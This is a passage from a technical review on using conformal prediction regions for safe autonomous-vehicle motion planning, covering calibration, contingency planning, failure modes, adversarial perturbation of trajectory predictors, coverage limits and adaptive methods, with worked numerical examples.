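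They compared the two approaches on simulated pedestrians over 100 random splits of the data, with a coverage target of 95%. Boole's inequality gave an average coverage of 99.45%, and the single score gave 95.58% with much smaller circles. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, coverage was 99.3% and 95.3%, but the single score shrank the regions less. They suspect this is because extreme errors are rarer for the jet. Boole's inequality sets the radius far out in the tail of the error distribution, so it enlarges the regions most when the tail is long.

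Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, extend the single score to cover all agents as well as all steps. They also handle requirements that link different moments, such as "reach the far side within ten seconds, and until then stay 1.5 metres from everyone", which they write in a formal language called signal temporal logic. A planner cannot check such a requirement one step at a time, so theirs looks for the worst combination of movements inside the regions and plans for it.

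Control engineers have a related tool called a tube, a band around the planned path that should contain the system's actual path. Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, calibrates the whole tube as a single object and proves that if the planner has a solution now and the error stays within the tube, the planner will also have a solution at the next step. The proof covers linear systems with disturbances that add to the motion. A car's steering makes it nonlinear, and Calafiore leaves a full nonlinear theory as an open problem.

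### Different confidence for different steps

Another way to save room is to divide the total failure rate unevenly across the steps, which Boole's inequality allows. With 20 steps and a total of 5%, the first ten steps could have a failure rate of 0.1% each and the last ten 0.4% each. The near circles become a little larger, and the distant circles, which are most likely to block the road, become smaller.

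In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the planner chooses the confidence level. The paper's first planner works on a grid. Its confidence for each place and time is the share of calibration runs in which the largest error was smaller than the distance from that place to the nearest forecast position. For example, if the largest error was below 2 metres in 97% of the runs, a spot 2 metres from the nearest forecast position has a confidence of 97%. The planner then balances travel time against confidence. The chance of a violation along the route is at most the sum of the steps' shortfalls from 100% confidence, provided that each confidence level holds for its step.

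Their second planner works in continuous space and replans as it goes. It requires high confidence at the next step and lowers the requirement linearly over the rest of the plan. For a 20-step plan that starts near 99.9% and ends at 90%, the failure probabilities allowed at each step add up to more than 100%, so the bound on the whole plan guarantees nothing. The robot carries out only the first part of each plan, where the confidence is highest, so this matters less than it seems.

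When new errors no longer look like the old ones, this second planner stops relying on a fixed calibration set and instead widens the regions after each miss and narrows them after each hit. This keeps the share of misses over a long period near the target. The guarantee is weaker than 95% for each drive, because a robot could meet it even if all its misses fell within one minute. The evidence for the planner is still thin, since Liang and colleagues demonstrate it in a simulated scene with three obstacles, where a version without the adaptive regions collided.

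### Plans that stay solvable

Replanning can also leave a robot with no valid plan, even if it had one earlier. Suppose a robot must reach a certain spot at step 20. At step 0, the forecast circle for a nearby pedestrian just misses that spot, and the planner finds a route. At step 2, a new forecast moves the circle over the spot. No plan can then reach the spot, so the theorem's third condition fails.

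*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) solves this for tasks with a fixed end, where each new plan covers the time that remains. The method first makes all the circles valid together, across every forecast made at every step for every later step. As in the previous method, each recording gets a single score. To compute it, the method divides each error in the recording by the largest error of the same kind in the training data, then takes the largest result.

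If all the circles hold at once, the pedestrian at step 20 must be inside the circle drawn at step 0 and also inside the one drawn at step 2. She is therefore in the overlap, and the robot only has to keep its distance from one of the two circles. The planner may use whichever of the old and new circles is more convenient:

max over s ≤ t of [c(x, ŷ_s) − L × C_s] ≥ 0,

where *ŷ_s* and *C_s* are the forecast and the radius from step *s*. A new forecast can only add options, so the plan from the previous step remains allowed. By induction, if the optimisation has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. The third condition shrinks to a single check before the robot sets off.

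Stamouli and colleagues tested the circles on 1,000 trajectories with a target of 90%. Their circles held in 973 and those of the 2022 scheme from Lindemann and colleagues in 984, so both were cautious, but the new ones were somewhat tighter despite covering many more forecasts. In the one run compared in detail, the older planner lost its solution at step 2, as described above, while the new one reached the target. The method does not help if there is no safe plan at the start. It also assumes a fixed end time, which a taxi that drives all day does not have.

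### When planning for the worst case loses nothing

The circle makes the proof convenient, but it might lead to wasteful decisions. It discards nearly all of the predictor's information about which positions are likely, so the planner gives the least likely point inside it the same weight as the centre. A planner that uses the full distribution ought to make better decisions.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies a risk-averse agent, one that wants the best result it can secure with a stated probability, such as 95%. In finance, this quantity is called the value at risk. The paper proves that if the agent knows only a prediction set and its coverage, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome inside the set is least bad. It also proves that if the set is well designed, this rule does as well as any rule that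 uses the full distribution.

Simeone (2026) proves in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a plan's value at risk equals its worst-case score over the best valid prediction set for that plan. For any plan, such as slowing down, the value at risk *V* is the highest score that the plan reaches with probability at least 95%. The set of all pedestrian movements for which the plan scores at least *V* contains the pedestrian's true movement with probability at least 95%, so it is a valid prediction set, and the plan's worst score inside it is *V*. No other valid set can give the plan a better worst case, because the plan would then reach that higher score with probability at least 95%, and *V* is already the highest such score. An agent that considers every valid set and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case score in any of them therefore finds the plan with the highest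 value at risk.

Any valid prediction set gives a valid safety guarantee, even if another set would be better. The ordinary circle is safe, but it may make the vehicle drive more slowly than necessary. Simeone's proof is for a set that covers 95% of outcomes in each particular situation. Conformal prediction covers 95% on average over situations, and Kiyani and colleagues prove their results for that case.

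Both proofs assume that the agent's action does not affect the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) covers the case where it does. Each action then has its own prediction set, and it is an open question which guarantee the sets must satisfy to justify planning for the worst case.

The result also depends on what the agent wants. An agent that maximises its average score needs the full distribution, as Simeone shows. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider an agent that wants a low average loss but has only the prediction set. The worst average loss that it can face is

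L = ℓ_in + α × max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0),

where *ℓ_in* is the largest loss inside the set, *ℓ_out* is the largest loss outside it, and *α* is the probability of being outside.

The second term can reverse the decision. Suppose the loss from holding speed past the kerb is at most 1 if the pedestrian stays in her region and 1,000 if she does not, because the car hits her at full speed. The loss from slowing down is at most 5 if she stays and 100 if she does not. A planner that considers only the region compares 1 with 5 and holds its speed. With *α* at 5%, the formula gives about 51 for holding speed and 9.75 for slowing down, so a planner that uses the average slows down. Lindemann and colleagues' planner considers only the region. It limits how often the car comes too close, but does not try to make the remaining 5% of cases less deadly. In Wang and Dobriban's experiments on medical diagnosis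 and other high-stakes decisions, including the second term reduced critical mistakes, most of all when errors outside the set led to large losses.

Even for a risk-averse agent, the best prediction set depends on the agent's objective. Kiyani and colleagues construct the set from the outcomes for which the chosen action scores above a threshold, and it need not be a circle or any other region defined by a threshold on an error score.

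Suppose that the sideways forecast error for the pedestrian at the kerb follows a bell curve at three seconds, and that 95% of errors lie within 1.8 metres on either side. In half of the other 5%, she steps back onto the pavement, away from the car. A region for the car can leave that side open and allow the whole 5% on the road side, which reduces the limit there from 1.8 metres to about 1.5 and the clearance the car needs from 3.3 metres to 3.0. A delivery robot on the pavement would need the mirror image of this region, from the same predictor and the same recordings. The team that builds the predictor therefore cannot design the best region without knowing what the planner is for. It can provide a circle that is valid for both machines, but each will then leave unnecessary space on one side.

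## How does a forecasting error become an unsafe plan?

A forecasting error is dangerous if it makes the car's plan worse, or leaves the plan unchanged when it should have changed. Suppose the car in the running example now approaches at 13 metres per second (47 km/h), and its centre will again pass 2 metres from the spot where the pedestrian stands. In one case, the predictor expects her to stay on the kerb, but she is 1 metre into the road when the car arrives. The car is nearly 2 metres wide, so it hits her. In the other case, the predictor expects her to be 1 metre into the road, but she stays on the kerb. The car brakes unnecessarily, and a driver following too closely may run into it. Both forecasts are wrong by 1 metre, so they get the same score on a distance-based measure.

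Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) tried to build this asymmetry into the score in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*. In one of their simulated scenes, another vehicle approaches the ego vehicle head-on, and two forecasts of its path have the same distance error. They calculated how strongly the ego vehicle's planning cost reacts to small changes in each path. The result was 0.90 for the forecast in which the other vehicle veers into the ego vehicle's path, 0.21 for the one in which it steers away, and 0.57 for its true path.

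Their adjusted score adds a penalty when this sensitivity is higher for the forecast than for the true path. It therefore penalises false alarms but adds nothing when a forecast wrongly places a real hazard out of the way, which can cause a collision. It is hard to find one measure that catches every serious error. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) compared distance error with three measures based on the whole driving system, and each caught failures that the others missed.

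### Missing and mislabelled agents

Like the half-hidden child behind the parked van, a pedestrian whom the perception software misses gets no forecast, so the planner can hold its speed. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at *a* needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 13 metres per second and a hard 6 metres per second squared, that is about 14 metres. If the software first detects the pedestrian when she is in the lane 10 metres ahead, the car brakes as hard as it can and still hits her at 7 metres per second (25 km/h).

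If an agent is mislabelled, the predictor forecasts the wrong kind of motion for it. Suppose the person at the kerb is a cyclist rolling slowly along the pavement, and the software labels her a pedestrian. The predictor forecasts that she will cross at walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second, and reach the car's path in 1.4 seconds. Cycling at 4 metres per second, she would reach it in half a second. The car covers about 12 metres, most of its stopping distance, in the 0.9 seconds between those two times.

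The opposite errors lead to unnecessary manoeuvres. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there. Ivanovic and Pavone describe a car that swerves because its software has the position of a real vehicle slightly wrong.

Small errors in a correctly labelled agent's position or speed can also grow over the course of a forecast. If the tracker overestimates someone's speed by half a metre per second, a constant-velocity forecast is 1.5 metres off after three seconds. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, simulated a car that crosses an intersection while measuring another car's position and speed with random errors. They trained a generative model to find sequences of 23 such errors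 that lead to a collision. Collisions were much more common when the other car came from the opposite side of the intersection than from the left or right.

### The wrong mode, or no mode at all

Suppose the predictor lists the pedestrian correctly and gives "waits" a weight of 0.7 and "crosses" 0.3. A planner that uses only the most likely mode keeps the car at its current speed. If she is 30 metres ahead, the car has to start braking within 1.2 seconds to stop in time. If she steps out and "crosses" becomes the more likely mode only after 1.5 seconds, the car has 10.5 metres left to brake and hits her at 6.6 metres per second.

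The predictor may not have made an error here. If its weights are right, she crosses in 3 out of 10 such encounters, and the planner has prepared for none of them. A more accurate predictor helps only if it can tell earlier whether she will cross.

Averaging the modes into one path seems like a compromise, but can be worse than either. Suppose the pedestrian will either wait or set off at once, in which case she will be 4 metres into the road when the car passes. The weighted average puts her 1.2 metres into the road, where she will be in neither case. A predictor that must output a single path and is trained to minimise squared error learns to make exactly this forecast, because

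0.7x² + 0.3(4 − x)²

is smallest at *x* = 1.2.

On its original course, the car passes with its centre 2 metres from the pedestrian whether she waits or crosses, because she is on one side of it if she waits and on the other if she crosses. The averaged forecast puts her only 0.8 metres from the car's course, on the side where she waits. A planner with a safety distance of 1.5 metres therefore moves the car 0.7 metres towards the centre of the road. If she crosses, the car now passes 1.3 metres from her, which breaks the safety distance that the original course would have kept.

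### Regions that are too small

Prediction regions avoid the choice between modes, but only if they are large enough. In the last section's example, 95% of the sideways forecast errors lay within 1.8 metres on either side of the forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve and all grow by 50%, the same region contains the pedestrian only 81% of the time. The optimiser still finds a path that keeps the required distance and reports no problem.

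Prediction errors do sometimes grow this much. Bouzidi and colleagues tested the predictor Wayformer, counting only the best of its six predicted paths. Its average error was 0.57 metres on nuPlan's general test data and 0.87 metres in 50 scenes they selected because the ego vehicle's path conflicted with another road user's. A region sized using errors from ordinary traffic may therefore be too small in the scenes where the car needs it most.

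Some planners adjust their margins while driving, based on a network's estimate of its uncertainty about the scene. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety then depends on that estimate. If the network underestimates the risk in a scene unlike its training data, the margin will be too small.

### Forecasts that keep changing

If two modes have nearly equal weights, a slight change in the pedestrian's posture can make "crosses" more likely in one cycle and "waits" more likely in the next. A planner that follows the most likely mode then alternately brakes and releases the brakes. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared for half a second, holds its speed for half a second and keeps alternating, the car needs about 25 metres to stop instead of the 14 it would need with steady braking. Each plan is reasonable given its forecast, but together they use up the distance the car had to stop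 in.

Bouzidi and colleagues saw jerky driving when forecasts were unstable, and the planner's optimisation had trouble converging. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, however, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) found only a weak link between a forecast's stability and driving performance.

### Two forecasts that cannot both come true

Many predictors forecast each agent separately. Suppose a cyclist is riding along the edge of the road towards where the pedestrian is standing. The most likely forecast for the pedestrian is that she steps out, and for the cyclist that he rides straight on. If both came true, they would collide.

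The pedestrian may wait, or the cyclist may brake or swerve around her into the car's lane. The planner leaves room for a pedestrian at the edge of the road and a cyclist on a straight course, but may leave no room for the swerve. This can happen even when each forecast is reasonable on its own.

If two people's forecasts each have a weight of 0.6 but can't both come true because the people would collide, a planner that treats the forecasts as independent still gives the combination a probability of 0.36. That leaves only 0.64 for the combinations that can happen, so the planner underestimates at least some of them. A predictor that forecasts both people together can rule out the collision, but it has to represent many more combinations. With six forecasts per person, there are 36 combinations for two people and more than two billion for twelve.

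### A correct forecast that arrives late

A forecast can be right and still come too late. If the car travels for *τ* seconds before it begins to brake, it needs

vτ + v² / 2a

to stop. A delay of half a second adds 6.5 metres, for a total of about 20.6. Suppose the pedestrian steps into the lane 15 metres ahead. A car that brakes immediately stops just short of her. If it brakes half a second later, it hits her at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h).

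Half a second is a realistic delay. The simulated car of Lindemann and colleagues replanned twice a second, so a change just after one cycle had to wait almost half a second for the next. The predictor also takes time to run. The largest one that Bouzidi and colleagues tested needed 60 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, during which the car travels 0.8 metres. Such predictors also work from a recording of recent motion, and just after someone steps off the kerb, most of that recording shows her standing still.

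Tran and colleagues tested how much slow predictors matter by changing the speed of a simulator. In real time, a simple constant-velocity predictor that took 0.001 seconds got a driving score of 0.753, and a predictor that looked up similar past trajectories took 0.224 seconds and scored 0.526. When they slowed the simulator to give the software about 30 times as long, the scores were 0.761 and 0.692, so most of the real-time gap came from computation time. The planner in this test called the predictor many times while searching for a plan, so the gap reflects both old forecasts and less time to compare plans.

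### One first move for several futures

Contingency planning, which starts the plans for different modes with the same commands, is the main reply to the problem of the wrong mode. The planner finds all these plans, or branches, by solving one optimisation problem:

minimise w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …

where *J* is the cost of each branch, such as lost time and discomfort, and *w* is its weight, often the probability of the mode. There are two main constraints. Each branch must avoid the agents where its own mode places them, and all branches must use identical commands until a chosen moment, the branching time. The car then follows the branch that matches what the pedestrian has done. The planner still replans every cycle, as in ordinary MPC.

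The weights affect the planner's objective but not its constraints. "Crosses" may have a weight of only 0.3, but the car must still be able to stop if the pedestrian crosses. In the example with the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, suppose it takes 1.5 seconds to find out what she will do. If the car slows at 1.25 metres per second squared during that time and she crosses, it can then brake hard and stop about 1.6 metres short of her, whereas the car hit her when the planner used only the most likely mode. If she waits, the car has lost less than 2 metres per second of speed.

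Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, compared the options in 100 simulated merges among three other vehicles:

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for the likeliest mode | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| One plan that must suit four modes at once | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Two branches with a shared beginning | 96 | 4 | 0 |

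A single plan that had to suit several possible futures avoided collisions, but it gave up almost twice as often as the planner that considered only one future. The branching planner did better because it took into account that the car would know more later. Zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, and a simple driver model controlled the other vehicles.

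The branching time is hard to choose. If it is too early, the car commits before it knows what the other person will do, and if it is too late, the car may miss its chance to act. In an intersection scene with 12 other road users, the planner needed 1.7 seconds to be reasonably sure which future would occur, but the car could keep both of its preferred options open for only 0.9 seconds. The planner therefore replaced the more ambitious option with a cautious one that allowed a longer wait, and the car completed the turn. A version without this check failed to cross.

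An earlier experiment shows why one fixed plan is often not enough. In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) simulated a left turn across the path of an oncoming car that might or might not yield. A planner with a single fixed path can either wait for the other car to pass, which is slow, or assume it will yield, which is dangerous. The contingency planner finished as quickly as an expert driver and without a near-collision in 28 of 30 runs. The planner that assumed the other car would yield did so in 9, and the planner that waited did so in none.

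The researchers built these scenes to require contingency planning and trained their model on examples of the same choices. Their planner also predicts how the other driver will respond when the ego vehicle edges into the intersection, so it is a form of joint planning. Bouzidi and colleagues' planner keeps the forecast separate.

Contingency planning protects the car only against futures for which the plan has a branch. If the predictor outputs only "waits" and "walks across", and the pedestrian runs out and then turns back, neither branch is guaranteed to be safe. An agent missing from the object list has no branch either, although engineers can add one for someone who might be hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van at a crossing.

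The planner can also consider only as many branches as it can compute in time. In the merging tests, a planner with four branches and no method for selecting them took 233 milliseconds per plan, more than twice the 100 milliseconds between steps. Zheng and colleagues warn that dropping branches to save time can discard critical scenarios. Keeping only the most likely modes brings back the original problem, because an unlikely mode may be the dangerous one. Bouzidi and colleagues' method merges modes that leave the car similar room to drive, so that each merged branch is safe for all the modes in it. But if too many branches remain, it also keeps only the most probable.

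Zheng and colleagues describe a set of states from which no command can prevent a failure, and a car may already be in one when it detects the hazard. A car travelling at 13 metres per second is in this set if someone steps into its lane 8 metres ahead and it has no room to swerve. A contingency planner can avoid entering such a state only if one of its branches included that person before she appeared.

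### Errors caused on purpose

Someone may also try to mislead the predictor. An adversarial attack makes small changes to a system's input to cause a large error in its output. For a predictor, the input can be the observed path of another vehicle. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of such attacks.

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested two predictors against changes to a vehicle's past path that a real vehicle could make. On recordings from German roundabouts, changes of up to 0.25 metres raised the average error of the predictor Trajectron++ from 0.12 metres to 4.99 metres, but raised that of ADAPT from 0.54 metres to only 0.66 metres. On data from a driving simulator, both predictors'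 errors grew by smaller factors than Trajectron++'s had on the roundabouts. Vulnerability therefore depends heavily on the predictor and the data. Schumann and colleagues note that attacks often carry over between predictors trained on similar data, so changing the predictor may not be enough.

An error of 5 metres is large enough to move a vehicle out of the car's path in the forecast, or into it. The car might then fail to brake for a real hazard, or brake hard for no reason. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists collisions among the possible effects and describes attacks on both the observed paths and the map that a predictor uses. *DTP-Attack* (2026) warns that a compromised predictor could catastrophically misinterpret nearby traffic. Schumann and colleagues measured only the forecasts, with no planner or vehicle acting on them, so their results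 don't show how often such errors would cause a crash.

Their defence, randomized smoothing, runs the predictor on 20 slightly different copies of the observed path and averages the forecasts, so a change designed to exploit one exact input has less effect. In the worst case above, the best version of this defence, which also added noise during training, reduced the error under attack from 4.99 metres to 0.49. But it raised the error without an attack from 0.12 metres to 0.38, so forecasts would be less accurate in ordinary driving. For ADAPT, one version reduced the error both with and without an attack. Averaging may also produce a path that nobody would take, if some copies lead to "turns" and others to "goes straight".

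Other defences try to detect misleading paths before the planner relies on them, or train the predictor on attacked examples. Contingency planning helps if one of the remaining modes still matches what the attacker does, but an attack can distort all the modes at once. The 95% guarantee in the predictor's contract doesn't cover attacks unless the people in the calibration data were also trying to mislead the predictor.

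## What does the guarantee leave out?

Even if nobody reacts to the car or tries to mislead its predictor, a passenger can learn little about her own drive from a 95% guarantee. The figure is an average over all the drives the car might make. Suppose nine drives in ten are ordinary, and one in ten is hard, for example because a school has just let out. If everyone stays inside their regions in 99% of the ordinary drives and 59% of the hard ones, the overall coverage is

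0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

The predictor meets its contract, yet someone leaves their region in two out of every five hard drives.

### Coverage scene by scene

Statisticians call this average *marginal coverage*. *Conditional coverage* is stronger because the region must contain the true outcome 95% of the time in each particular situation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

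Engineers would prefer conditional coverage, but no useful method can provide it without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that a method that guarantees it for every possible distribution must produce regions of infinite average size in almost every situation. Roughly, this is because a car never meets exactly the same situation twice. Unless engineers assume that similar situations lead to similar errors, recordings from other kerbs and days are no evidence about the current situation, and only a region that covers the whole street is certain to be large enough.

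A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group of situations that makes up at least 10% of drives. Engineers can meet it by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. If a group makes up 10% of drives and its regions miss more than 5% of the time, that group alone pushes the overall miss rate above 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. But with bell-curve errors, this widens a sideways margin from 1.8 metres to 2.6. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that works for all distributions can do substantially better.

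The practical compromise is to choose the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this with nuPlan recordings, aiming for 90% coverage over an eight-second forecast:

| Kind of scene | Average region, square metres | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96 | 96.9% |
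| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 118 | 92.8% |
| Lane changes | 233 | 88.3% |
| Intersections | 691 | 91.6% |

Separate calibration brought coverage near or above the target in every group, although lane changes fell slightly short. But the regions at intersections grew to 691 square metres, about the area of 100 metres of two-lane road, which is too large for a planner to steer around. In one intersection scene, a vehicle turned left while every mode had it changing lanes to the right. The coverage figures are also generous, because Shu and colleagues count a forecast as correct if the region around any one of its modes contains the true path, whereas a planner would have to avoid the regions around all of them.

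Finer groups need more data. Ten yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness or a child nearby, define 1,024 groups. Each group needs at least 399 recordings for 20 steps at a 5% failure rate, so the total is more than 400,000, and the rare combinations take far more driving to collect. For robots that touch objects, *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) describes an alternative that uses a decision tree to find groups with similar errors. Coverage within each group is still an average, however the engineers choose the groups.

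The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets engineers might have collected, so coverage from any one set may be lower, but a slightly larger radius can fix this. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a constant-velocity predictor forecasts vehicles' positions six seconds ahead. With 1,000 calibration recordings and a 90% target, the usual radius averaged 24.0 metres, but only 55% of the calibration sets gave a radius that covered at least 90% of new cases. A corrected radius of 24.8 metres raised that share to 89%.

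### Rare events

A 5% failure rate that is acceptable in a laboratory is too high for a taxi fleet. If 1,000 cars each make 20 drives a day, someone leaves their predicted region in up to 1,000 of those drives. Most of these will end safely, because the car may still miss the person by a wide margin. But if one in a thousand of them ends in a collision, the fleet could have a collision every day.

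Suppose engineers want a failure rate of one in ten million instead. For a finite radius, the number of recordings *K* must satisfy

K ≥ 1/d − 1,

where *d* is the failure rate allowed for that radius. Boole's inequality divides one in ten million among 20 steps, so *d* is one in 200 million, and the engineers need about 200 million recorded trajectories. With one score for the whole trajectory, *d* stays at one in ten million, and about ten million recordings are enough.

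A large fleet could collect this many trajectories. At half a second per step, each lasts ten seconds, so ten million of them total about 28,000 hours. That is more than 20 times the size of nuPlan, but 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would record it in three days. The 200 million trajectories would take eight weeks. Making the trajectories independent is harder, because those recorded on the same street in the same week share weather, roadworks and often people. The guarantee also covers only ten seconds. A 15-minute trip contains 90 such stretches, so the bound for a whole trip rises to about one in 110,000.

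The radius is a bigger obstacle because, with the minimum number of recordings, it depends on the largest score in the set. In ten million recordings, that score might come from a tracker that confused two people, or from a pedestrian who was hit by a cyclist. If every circle is large enough to cover such a case, the car may have no room to drive.

Engineers can collect less data if they assume a shape for the distribution of rare errors. This gives up the strength of conformal prediction, which needs no such assumption, and the safety margin then depends heavily on the shape they choose. Suppose that 95% of sideways errors at one step are below 1.8 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 4.9 metres fails once in ten million cases. If large errors become rarer only exponentially, the margin has to be 9.7 metres for the same failure rate. A few thousand recordings contain almost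 no evidence about which shape is right.

### A valid region without a valid plan

Coverage concerns where people go, but the car also needs a plan it can carry out. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which describes a robot planner with conformal regions, notes that its coverage result applies only to the listed objects and times, not between those times, and does not imply that the robot has a feasible response.

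At driving speed, a car can hit someone between the moments the planner checks. A car travelling at 13 metres per second covers 6.5 metres in half a second. Suppose a plan places it 3.25 metres before a pedestrian at one step and 3.25 metres past her at the next. Both positions satisfy the required distance of 3.2 metres, which is a safety distance of 1.5 metres plus a radius of 1.7 metres. A planner that checks only those two moments can approve a path that runs through her. Engineers have to check the path at shorter intervals or add a margin for the car's movement between steps.

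Sometimes there is no plan to approve. If a pedestrian's circle suddenly grows to block the lane 10 metres ahead, a car that needs 14 metres to stop can't satisfy the distance rule by braking. The safety theorem assumes that this never happens, and Lindemann and colleagues softened the distance rule in their driving test so that the planner would always have a solution. With this change, known as a slack variable, the rule becomes

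‖p − ŷ‖ ≥ ε + C − s,

where *s* is the amount by which the planner may break the rule. In the usual form, the planner pays a heavy penalty for any *s* above zero, so it breaks the rule only when it has to. The theorem does not cover the steps at which it does. The bound for the whole drive is then

P(too close) ≤ P(someone outside) + P(no valid plan at some step).

The chance that the planner finds no valid plan can be larger than the chance of a coverage failure. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, using prediction regions that change size during the flight. With a 5% allowed failure rate, the planner had a solution in only 81% of 1,000 runs. The drone avoided the frisbee in all of those runs, but that success rate excludes the other 19%. If a car had no valid plan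 at some point in 19% of its drives, adding a 5% coverage failure rate would give an overall failure bound of 24%.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, include these cases in the guarantee. Their robot first plans with soft constraints, then checks the resulting path against the regions. If the path fails, the robot checks a set of slowing, holding and turning manoeuvres, and if those fail too, it brakes. Their theorem limits the long-run share of steps at which the robot comes too close to

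δ + r + N + B,

where *δ* is the target miss rate and *r* is a term that shrinks to zero over time. *N* is the share of steps at which the robot found no action that passed the check, and *B* is the share at which it had lost track of someone relevant. If *δ* is 5% and *N* is 3%, the bound is at least 8%. This version of the guarantee is more useful because operators can count *N* from the robot's logs. They can't count *B* in the same way, since a robot doesn't know whom it has failed to see.

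### When places, weather or behaviour change

The guarantee also requires the people in the calibration data to move like the people the car will meet. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses real driving data to test two cases where they might not. In one, calibrating in Boston and driving in Singapore made almost no difference, because 90% of prediction errors were below 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. This may be because the simple predictor uses only speed and heading. A neural network that has learned the habits of Boston's drivers could do worse in Singapore.

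Calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on turning ones reduced coverage from the target of 90% to 66.9%. A new roadworks diversion that makes everyone turn could have the same effect in a city the car knows well. To restore coverage, the researchers assumed that errors could grow by up to 8 metres and added this to the radius, which rose from about 20 metres to 31. But someone has to choose this allowance before seeing the new traffic. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes using a generative model of the new environment when recordings are missing, and enlarging the regions to allow for differences between the model and reality.

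Adaptive conformal prediction, the method behind Liang and colleagues' second planner, doesn't need an estimate of the change in advance. For a target miss rate of 5%, the method keeps a working failure rate *d* and updates it after every step:

d(new) = d(old) + γ × (0.05 − m).

Here *m* is 1 for a miss, when the pedestrian was outside her circle, and 0 for a hit, when she was inside. The engineers choose the learning rate *γ*. The usual rank formula then gives the new radius from the new *d* and recent errors, for example the last 30. A miss lowers *d* by 0.95*γ*, which tends to enlarge the circle. A hit raises *d* by 0.05*γ*, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

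The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After *T* steps that start at *d*₀ and end at *d*_T,

share of misses = 0.05 + (d₀ − d_T) / (γT).

The value of *d* can't drift far. If it falls below zero, the circle becomes infinite, nobody can be outside it, and *d* rises again. If it rises above one, the circle becomes empty, every step is a miss, and *d* falls. The numerator therefore stays small as *T* grows, so the share of misses approaches 5%.

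The proof requires no assumptions about how people move, so it holds even if their behaviour changes every minute, including in response to the car's driving. For the same reason, it can't guarantee anything about a particular step, as *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes. A useless rule that drew an infinite circle at 95 steps out of 100 and no circle at the other five would also have a 5% miss rate. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) define their safety target as an average over an endless run.

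The guarantee applies over the long term, which can be very long. In a worked example, Sheng and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.0008 and a window of 30 errors. With these settings, the formula allows the share of misses after *T* steps to exceed 5% by up to 63.5/*T*. For a 30-second drive with two steps per second, the allowed excess is more than 100 percentage points, so the formula sets no limit. The allowed excess falls to one percentage point only after 6,350 steps, or about 53 minutes. Until then, the regions adapt mainly because new errors enter the window.

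A higher learning rate shortens the wait but makes the regions change size abruptly. If *γ* is 0.05 and *d* starts at 0.05, one miss lowers *d* to 0.0025. The required rank is then 31, but the window holds only 30 errors, so the circle is infinite and the planner has no solution for the next 12 steps, or six seconds at two steps per second. Dixit and colleagues replace the infinite radius with the largest error that is physically possible in one step, and combine several learning rates. They still attribute the 19% of runs without a solution to sudden changes in region size. But when the planner had a solution, the drone's average distance from the frisbee was about half what it was under an older, more cautious method.

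Adaptive regions also adjust late, because the error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds after the predictor makes it. When snow begins to fall, the first pedestrians who slip or hurry may be outside their circles before the circles grow.

### Choosing the plan that looks safest

A planner that compares many candidate paths can go wrong even if every risk estimate is right on average. Suppose 20 paths all pass a pedestrian at a true distance of 1.5 metres. The planner estimates each distance from a few simulated futures, with unbiased, independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and picks the path with the largest estimate. On average, the largest of 20 such errors is about 1.87 standard deviations, so the chosen path appears to leave 2.4 metres when it really leaves 1.5.

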